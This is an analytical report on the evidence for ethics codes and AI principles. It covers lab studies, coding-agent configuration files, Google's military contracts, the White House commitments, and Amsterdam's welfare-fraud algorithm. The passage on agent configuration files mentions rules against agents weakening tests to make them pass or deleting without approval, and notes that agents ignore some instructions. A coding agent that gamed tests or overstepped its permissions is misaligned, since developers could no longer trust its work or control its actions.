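Companies had codes of conduct long before they had AI, and researchers have often studied whether the codes work. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) found at least 79 empirical studies, with conflicting results. About 35% reported that codes were effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed findings. One study suggested that codes could be counterproductive.

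A tally like this can make codes look worse than they are, because a small study that misses a real effect counts as a failure for the code. It can also make them look better than they are, because 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions, and a manager who has paid for a code may well believe it works. Only five of the studies were laboratory experiments.

One of those experiments, by Hegarty and Sims in 1979, did find an effect. They had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter from the president did not mention ethics. The 1998 experiment on business students that McNamara and colleagues used as their model found no significant effect.

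The control groups may explain part of the difference between the kickback experiment and the ACM one, since Hegarty and Sims compared an ethical message with silence. The sender may matter too. Their students heard from the head of the company, who could presumably reward or punish them, while the ACM code came from an outside association that fewer than half of the developers had heard of. The experiment in *Effective, but not all the time* (2021) supports this second explanation. It kept the content of a company's code the same but varied its tone and whether the executive board had signed it. The signature made the code more effective, but the tone made no difference.

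This evidence suggests that "do codes work?" is too broad a question, and that employees may pay more attention to a principle if they think their superiors mean it. It does not establish that a signed set of AI principles would prevent harm.

### Trials with people who build AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the ACM experiment with AI developers, and controlled experiments of any kind are rare in this field. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments. Recent studies describe practitioners as more aware of responsible AI than earlier studies did, but awareness makes a system safer only if it changes what practitioners do and those changes reduce harm.

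The most useful experiment looked at the systems themselves. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability from the sort of details found on a job application. The researchers already had test scores for the 20,000 people in question, so they could measure how wrong each algorithm was and in whose favour. They randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

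- a control group whose training data came from an unrepresentative sample
- a group with representative data
- a group with the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased
- a group with the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for such samples.

Most of the bias came from the data, and engineers with better data produced less biased algorithms. About a third of this benefit came from their working longer. The reminder about bias, the closest thing in the experiment to an ethics principle, did little to reduce bias. It did make the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic.

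The paper helped the engineers who understood it reduce bias. But most engineers who received it did not follow its advice, and their algorithms turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Understanding of the paper was not randomly assigned, so those who understood it may have been better engineers to begin with.

About four-fifths of the participants were university bootcamp students who wrote the algorithm as graded homework, and no employer used the results to hire anyone. Still, the experiment comes closer to measuring outcomes than the ACM study, because it measured what people built. It is also evidence that a few words about ethics can change a system, though the change may not be the intended one.

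A company could instead require its developers to work through ethical questions. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, studied five student teams whose course required them to use a nine-step method for ethical decisions. The teams did consider ethics, even though they had not chosen the method. But the study had no comparison group and relied on interviews after the course, so it is hard to tell how much the teams would have considered ethics without the method.

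### Principles in the instructions for coding agents

Developers now also write principles for software to follow. Coding agents, AI systems that write and change programs with some independence, read configuration files with instructions for working on a project. In *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) examined 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They used two language models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples by hand.

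About 39% of the files and 62% of the projects contained at least one such statement. Accountability appeared in 21% of files, transparency in 16%, privacy and security in 15%, and reliability and safety in 14%. Fairness appeared in only 6%, and the well-being of people, society and the environment in fewer than 1%. The counts are approximate because hand checks suggest that about 15% of the files the models picked out were included by mistake. The researchers also counted any instruction whose content fitted a principle, even if its author was only thinking about good engineering.

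Many of the instructions were far more specific than the principles they matched. Under accountability, an agent might have to get a person's approval before deleting anything. Under reliability, one file prohibited weakening tests just to make them pass. But the instructions also narrowed the principles. In the 93 files the researchers read closely for fairness, the instructions covered matters such as translation and access for disabled users, and none dealt with discrimination or bias. Fifteen files covered whether to credit AI for its contributions, and six of those required the agent to remove the credit.

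Gao and colleagues did not test whether the instructions change what agents do. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) partly answers this for project instructions in general, using scripts to check agents' code against the instructions in their files. The agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. A developer may not notice that an instruction is never followed because, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out, the files have no built-in way to confirm compliance.

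Compliance also doesn't show that an instruction had an effect, since the agent might have done the same thing without it. To measure the effect, researchers could give agents the same tasks with a specific instruction, with a vague appeal to ethics, or with neither. The last group would be the control that the ACM experiment lacked. Statistical power would be much less of a problem than with people. With 1,000 independent runs in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about six percentage points, although they would need a wide range of tasks for the result to apply beyond a few examples.

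Developers can enforce some rules through a project's settings instead of relying on the agent to follow them. Settings can block an agent from reading a file of passwords, or make it wait for approval before it publishes code. But settings and similar enforcement files made up only 1.4% of the files in which Gao and colleagues found ethics-related content. That figure may be too low, because their method could miss safeguards written as code, but most of the principles they found were requests in ordinary prose.

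## Company pledges: Google's AI principles and the White House commitments

The developers in these experiments lost nothing by choosing the ethical answer. A company may have to turn down a contract to keep its principles, so its record is better evidence of whether it will keep them when doing so costs money. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. Sixteen companies made a set of promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and by the end of 2024 they had published evidence of keeping about half of them.

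### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage as part of finding targets. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April 2018 to cancel the work, and that some resigned the next month. Google decided not to renew the contract and then, on 7 June, published seven principles for AI.

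Google called the principles "concrete standards", but most were as general as anyone else's. AI should "be socially beneficial", for example, and "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". The company was more specific in a separate list of things it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
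- surveillance that breaks norms accepted internationally
- technologies meant for purposes that conflict with generally accepted human rights or international law.

Only the item on weapons ruled something out regardless of its benefits or what other people accept. But it might not have covered Maven, since software that labels objects in drone footage is arguably not a weapon and has other uses. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

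Decisions that the principles clearly caused are hard to find. Staff had already forced Google out of Maven before it published them. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked the government certifications for parts of the contract, so it might have withdrawn anyway.

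In 2021, while the pledge was still in force, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to Israel's public bodies. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that the contract prevented both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the government. Google has said it does not direct this work at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. Biddle (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the customers include Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. Google had agreed to terms that would make its principles very difficult to enforce, however these customers used the services.

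### The 2025 revision

In February 2025 Google replaced its seven principles and list of exclusions with three tenets: "bold innovation", "responsible development and deployment" and "collaborative progress". Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the change with another executive. Their post, *Responsible AI*, did not mention weapons or surveillance.

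The executives gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users, and bodies such as the G7 had since published shared frameworks. They also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

In 2025 Google kept a commitment to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It also promised to make its own assessment of whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks. In 2018 it used almost the same words, but only for technologies that carried a general risk of harm. Since 2025 the same assessment has applied to weapons.

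Someone who believes that democratic countries need AI to defend themselves could reasonably think that the old pledge did more harm than good, and a company should be able to correct a principle it has come to think is wrong. Some of the stated reasons for the change are weaker. The spread of general-purpose AI makes it harder to promise that no customer will ever use a product in a weapon, but no harder to promise not to design weapons. The argument from competition is essentially that the pledge had become harder to keep, which is when a pledge is supposed to matter. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International both condemned the change.

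### Google's military work since the revision

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google supplied the Pentagon with AI agents for unclassified work. On 27 April the company amended its contract to cover classified work too, as it confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

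The new terms let the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes a clause against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and Google must help change its safety filters if the government asks. Experts quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said the Pentagon had no enforceable obligation to respect the limits.

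More than 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and the number later reached about a thousand. Roughly 4,000 had signed the Maven petition. Current and former staff told Nolan that they had less influence than in 2018, because layoffs had made jobs less secure and Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists that people used to organise. Competitors including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had also agreed to similar terms.

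A company that refused could lose business. When Anthropic insisted on explicit limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. A federal judge called the label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement while the case continued. Google had risked losing scarce engineers if it kept a military contract in 2018, but by 2026 it had less to fear from its staff and more to fear from the government if it turned one down.

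Google still turned down some military work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an ethics review. The ethical motive is more convincing here than in the JEDI case because Google did not advertise it and so gained no credit for it. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier. Perhaps it kept its habit of reviewing contracts after dropping the rule, or perhaps it never needed the rule to reject such a project.

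In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner describes trying to stop the classified contract while he was a research scientist at DeepMind. He proposed a body to review such work, but says senior policy staff let the proposal lapse. On his blog, turntrout, he points out that Hassabis and DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also objects to Hassabis's statement that "nothing's changed about our principles". That statement is hard to reconcile with the post Hassabis helped write in 2025.

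The dispute may have led some researchers to leave Google. Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive in August 2026, after a series of departures and what Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) called "a groundswell of pushback" from employees. But employees who spoke to Fortune (2026) complained about delayed models as well as defence contracts. Some researchers left for rival laboratories, and several of Google's rivals had signed similar deals, so military work probably doesn't explain every departure.

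Google maintains that it still follows its principles. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work") (王, 2026) reports that Google told the BBC in October 2026 that it checks public-sector contracts against them. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who had resigned that month, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no veto over that use. If he is right, restoring the 2018 list would achieve little by itself, because Google could not tell whether the Pentagon was complying on a classified network, and outsiders would know even less.

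We also don't know whether the original pledge prevented any harm. The protest kept Google's engineers out of Maven, a project they objected to, and may have delayed the Pentagon. But the data company Palantir took over the work when Google left, and it has since grown into a $13 billion programme. To show that anyone was safer, a researcher would need to know what Maven would have done with Google still involved, and almost all the relevant evidence is secret.

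### The White House commitments

The White House commitments were broader than Google's pledge. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues, but the White House set no penalties for breaking them and created no system for monitoring compliance.

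In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check whether companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using documents available by 31 December 2024, and the whole team then settled any disagreements.

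The two scorers initially agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderately good, since random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague promises. For instance, companies had promised to protect children without specifying how. Meta received the point for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

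The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined last, scored 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking or tracing AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
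| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top figure is inflated because half of the companies did not make models that produce sound or images and received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to 47%.

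The lowest figure, for weight security, is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 23% in their results but 17% in their summary, because Palantir has full marks in the first and zero in the second. Weight security comes last either way, but some of the companies mostly did not develop models, so it made little sense to ask them for this promise.

### What a score of zero means

Wang and colleagues could only score what companies had published, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that keeps its weights on an isolated network with armed guards would score zero, the same as one that keeps them on a laptop in an unlocked office, if neither described its security publicly. The careful company may have good reason to keep quiet, because a detailed description could help a thief.

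The scores can also give a company too much credit. A company earns a point for publishing a suitable document, but the practice it describes may work badly or exist mainly on paper. The scores are therefore an indirect measure of whether companies kept their promises, and an even less direct measure of whether anyone was safer. A customer or legislator who wants to question Apple about its testing can still use them as a list of places to start.

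The study also can't show how much the companies changed because of their promises. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models could do, but they had reason to do this without a pledge because it advertises the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies had promised to do what they were already doing. A better test would compare companies before and after they signed, alongside similar companies that never signed.

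Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites several people who said voluntary commitments were a good first step, because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. That seems reasonable, but a prototype is much more useful if somebody measures how well it works. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, adapted to what each company does, and public reports on how companies have kept them.

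OpenAI and Anthropic went further by signing agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, direct access to their models to assess risks. They were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government. A government tester with access to a model can find problems that its developer has missed or would prefer not to mention, which someone reading company web pages mostly cannot do.

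### Ethics and safety in OpenAI's public language

Researchers can also study a company's principles by counting how often it mentions them. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted key terms by computer and read the articles that mentioned ethics.

Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance chief whose previous job title at Uber included the word. By contrast, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Ethics was more common in research publications, where 31 of 180 mentioned it. Two of the three publications that mentioned it most had co-authors from outside OpenAI.

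Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has reduced ethics to a narrower, more technical concern with safety and neglected questions about justice and society, which they consider a case of ethics washing. The counts support the claim that OpenAI prefers the vocabulary of safety to that of ethics, but the accusation of ethics washing needs more evidence. Ethics washing normally involves advertising one's ethics, and OpenAI hardly used the word. It might be using "safety" for the same purpose, but researchers would have to compare its statements with its conduct to establish that.

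Word counts can mislead in other ways. Mentions of "policy" jumped to 143 in 2017, mostly because "policy" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Some early mentions of "safety" referred to software called Safety Gym. Wilfley and colleagues noticed both problems, which are a good reason to read the texts as well as count words.

A preference for the word "safety" might even be a good sign if it leads to tests that a model can fail. OpenAI shelved a model in 2026 because it did poorly in such tests, and calling the problem one of safety left potential users no less protected. But Wilfley and colleagues are right that a company can define safety narrowly. A model could pass every test of whether it helps with weapons and still treat job applicants unfairly.

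### What a public pledge is good for

Google's ban on weapons was specific. The company still dropped it, but the specific wording made the change obvious. If Google had only promised to be "socially beneficial", journalists would have struggled to show that anything had changed in 2025, and Turner would have had much less to quote to his superiors. By contrast, it is often hard to tell whether a company has broken its White House commitments.

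A company can also make a promise harder to abandon by writing it into a contract. The employer in the hiring example could require its supplier to pass the five-point test on career breaks before each update, and give an outside auditor the right to publish the results. The employer would then need the supplier's agreement to drop the test, and the auditor could tell applicants if it did. By contrast, Google's Pentagon contract sets limits that Google cannot enforce and requires it to loosen its filters on request. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a real guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published less of its contract than was known of Google's.

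Staff pressure still occasionally changes Google's policies. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its military contracts and spoke publicly despite restrictions on criticising the company. Breese reported in November that her challenge had helped force Google to reverse its policy of gagging former staff. The reversal did not change the Pentagon deal, but it matters because former employees are among the few people who can tell outsiders how Google applies its principles.

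Customers can also use a company's public statements against it. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's limits on military use before signing its own Pentagon deal. Some customers then boycotted ChatGPT, employees protested and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The earlier statement probably made the backlash stronger, because people could compare it with the deal, though the backlash might have happened anyway.

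## Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm: principles followed, then a pilot

Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair algorithm, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that staff should investigate. The city followed most of the usual advice on responsible AI, ran a silent trial and corrected a bias that the trial revealed. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model wrongly flagged a different set of people and sent more applicants to investigators. The city abandoned it that November.

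Outsiders know a lot about Smart Check because the city gave journalists several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on data it could not share under privacy law. The results appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, so small differences between numbers are weak evidence.

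### The childcare benefits scandal

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of people claiming childcare benefits. Over six years officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families in debt and pushed some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

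Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that rated applicants on crude factors such as gender, neighbourhood and whether they had children. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that only three of the nine met all the basic requirements. Amsterdam used the court's framework to manage the risks of Smart Check, which it had started designing in 2019.

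### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home, sometimes unannounced. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations, which can delay money that people badly need.

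Missing an error can also hurt an applicant, because people who receive too much must repay the excess. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. One document projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

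Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses, to calculate a risk score, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what had raised a score. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for them.

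The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of some group, the model could learn to flag that group too often. The investigations were also a poor sample of ordinary applications, because staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

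*Researchworthiness*, the official entry in the public Algorithm Register, lists assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights. It also describes human checks. One employee would decide whether each flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions meant to keep them from trusting the model too much. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

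### The people it would judge

City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know whether the model would be to her advantage or disadvantage. After two more meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop.

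*Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, describes the council as a valuable source of advice on the design. The council objected that using someone's year of birth to predict fraud was discriminatory, and the developers removed age and several other variables. But the council also objected to the whole project. It thought that processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough democratic control.

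The council pointed out that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, screening 1,600 applications would mean analysing the data of roughly 1,550 honest people to find about 50 dishonest ones. This somewhat understates the possible benefit, since the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could lead to debt, and caseworkers already read every application. The city accommodated the complaint about age without accepting the rest.

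### The silent trial

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was a silent trial, or very close to one, since the applications had already come in.

The model was biased against migrants and men. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model was never given anyone's nationality, so the difference must have come from other inputs.

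The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers made the opposite errors to the model, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. Without this comparison, the city might have assumed that its caseworkers were unbiased and that any bias in the model was new. Overall, though, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

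### Which errors should be equal

Whether a model is biased depends on which errors people count. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the group flagged** | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| **False discovery rate:** share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| **False positive share:** share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
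| **False positive rate:** share of people who did not need investigating but got a flag | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate:

Dutch: 34.58% × 39.60% ≈ 13.7%

Non-Dutch: 53.04% × 33.33% ≈ 17.7%

The model treated Dutch applicants better by the false positive share, because it wrongly flagged a smaller share of them. But non-Dutch applicants fared better by the false discovery rate, since flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often and so sent them to investigators on weaker grounds.

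The city faced the same kind of conflict as the employer with its graduates and career changers, and could not easily equalise both error measures. A higher threshold for non-Dutch applicants would have reduced wrongful flags among them, but the remaining flags would normally have been right even more often, widening the gap in the false discovery rate. To equalise both measures, the model would have had to flag the same share of each group and be wrong equally often about the people it flagged. Unless the city found better information about Dutch applicants, it would have had to deliberately make the model worse at judging non-Dutch ones.

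The false positive rate is a bigger problem. Dividing the share of each group that was wrongly flagged by the group's false positive rate gives the proportion who did not need investigating, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not need investigating would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

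Those proportions imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others deserved investigation, far more than the 7% or so of people whom caseworkers normally flagged. The figures probably describe cases like those in the training data, which staff had already found suspicious, so they are not evidence that migrants in general make more errors or commit more fraud.

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) has a decision tree for choosing between such measures. Users first choose whether to compare how often the model selects people from each group or how often it makes mistakes about them. If they choose mistakes and trust the labels in their data, they then decide whether their model leads to punishment or offers help. For a punitive model, they also decide whose treatment matters most. The tree leads to the false positive share if they choose everyone in a group, the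 false discovery rate if they choose the people who are flagged, and the false positive rate if they choose the people who should not have been flagged.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate gave too much weight to efficiency. The false positive share is also easier to calculate because it doesn't depend on how many guilty people the model missed, which is hard to find out if staff investigate only those it flags.

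That is a reasonable choice, but others are reasonable too. Someone the model flagged might care most about whether it applied the same standard of evidence to everyone, while an innocent applicant might care more about the false positive rate. A pilot can measure the gap between groups on each measure, and interviews can reveal how much an unnecessary home visit upsets people. Neither can settle whether it is worse to place more innocent people in one group under suspicion or to investigate the other group on weaker evidence. Mittelstadt's worry about translating principles into practice applies here even though the developers were conscientious, because the principle of fairness did not specify which measure to use.

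### Correcting the model

The developers tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Suppose staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western people in the data as worth investigating, but only 40 of 100 Western people. The developers could make both totals for the non-Western group 50 by counting each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter cases. Reversing these weights for the Western group would also give two totals of 50, so the model would no longer learn that people who resembled the non-Western group were more suspicious.

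Amsterdam adjusted the weights in these directions, which mostly worked on the 2021–22 applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, recalled that the project could continue "because it was fair".

But the city had corrected only for nationality, and the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, much as expected from the arithmetic. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already been more likely to flag wrongly. The city later said that its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

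Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Testers can check some of these combinations, but each additional split leaves fewer people in each group, and soon there are too few to distinguish bias from chance.

The city seems to have gone straight from this result to a live pilot. The Toronto team whose kidney model failed its first silent trial retrained the model and ran a second silent trial. Amsterdam could have done the same with applications from late 2022, which would have tested the correction on people whose data the developers had not already used.

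### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the corrected model in 2023, this time with real consequences. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers did, but it flagged more and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

The threshold was probably too low, because a model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious tends to flag too many people when few cases are suspicious. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. The return of bias was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

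Some of this reversal may have been luck. The 22% figure is a relative difference, and its reliability depends on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, or 80 men and 98 women. The standard error of the gap would be about 1.6 percentage points:

√[0.111 × 0.889 × (1/800 + 1/800)] ≈ 0.016

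The 2.2-point gap between men and women is only 1.4 standard errors. If the model treated both sexes equally, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between Dutch applicants and immigrants, which Lighthouse Reports describes as substantial.

The pattern also resembled the caseworkers' own bias against women and Dutch nationals. Staff decided which flags were wrong, so a change in how they judged cases could have contributed, as could a change in who applied. Either way, the result from one set of applicants did not hold for the next.

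### Whether the pilot had a comparator

The published accounts disagree about when the pilot ran. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, Openresearch.amsterdam April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August. Some may have counted preparation or given planned dates. The difference would matter if the mix of applicants changed over those months, but it doesn't alter the main result.

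The disagreement over who reviewed the applications is more serious. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the old process.

If caseworkers had screened the same applications without seeing the model's output, the city could have compared the two methods directly, counting how many people each flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and whom the errors affected. If the model had replaced the caseworkers, the city could only have compared the model's results with the caseworkers' results on earlier applicants, and any difference might have come from the applicants rather than the method.

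The register's description fits the second version better. In it, the model labelled each application, and an employee then checked the ones it had flagged. This human review may explain the disagreement, but it was not independent, because the employee knew the model had flagged the application and was not choosing from the full set. Staff could still refer unflagged applications to investigators, but that doesn't show whom they would have flagged without the model.

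A missing comparator might also explain why the city's evaluation seems more positive than the journalists' analysis. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with a rise in investigations and almost no improvement in accuracy. The two analyses may have used different baselines or definitions of a false positive.

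### The decision to stop

De Koning and others wanted more time, perhaps another 12 months, to test and refine the model. De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed in April 2024.

This can be seen as a success for testing. The silent trial showed that the first model was much more likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities, and the pilot showed that the correction had not lasted. The city stopped after about 1,600 applications, while the childcare scandal had continued for six years. Compared with launching the first model untested, the tests almost certainly protected people.

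Principles deserve some of the credit. The city looked for bias because it had decided that fairness mattered, and Groot Wassink acted on the result because he thought he could not defend a discriminatory algorithm. He said other parties would "rightly" have criticised him. Elected politicians could question him in public, which is stronger enforcement than most company principles have.

But if the city would otherwise never have built Smart Check, the pilot prevented nothing and probably caused some unnecessary investigations. The city also spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally.

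The condition for continuing was also impossible to meet, however long the pilot lasted or however good the model was. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman stopped because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". A limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum gap in the false positive share and a minimum number of applicants in each group, would have given the team a test it could pass or fail.

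### Testing on people who objected

Another view is that the city should not have run the pilot at all. The Participation Council had told it to stop more than a year earlier, but the city went ahead. City council members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. Applicants had no practical way to refuse, because they needed the money and the model screened every application.

The welfare applicants in the pilot carried most of its risk. If it failed, some of them would face an investigation they would otherwise have avoided, while much of the benefit of a success would go to later applicants and the city's budget. A patient asked to take a similar risk in a medical trial can usually decline and still receive ordinary treatment.

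The city could reply that caseworkers had never asked for consent either. Everyone who applies for welfare has to accept some checking, and the pilot only changed how the first part was done. A voluntary trial might also have been misleading, because people with something to hide would presumably have stayed out. The council, as an advisory body, could not give or refuse consent on behalf of every applicant in Amsterdam.

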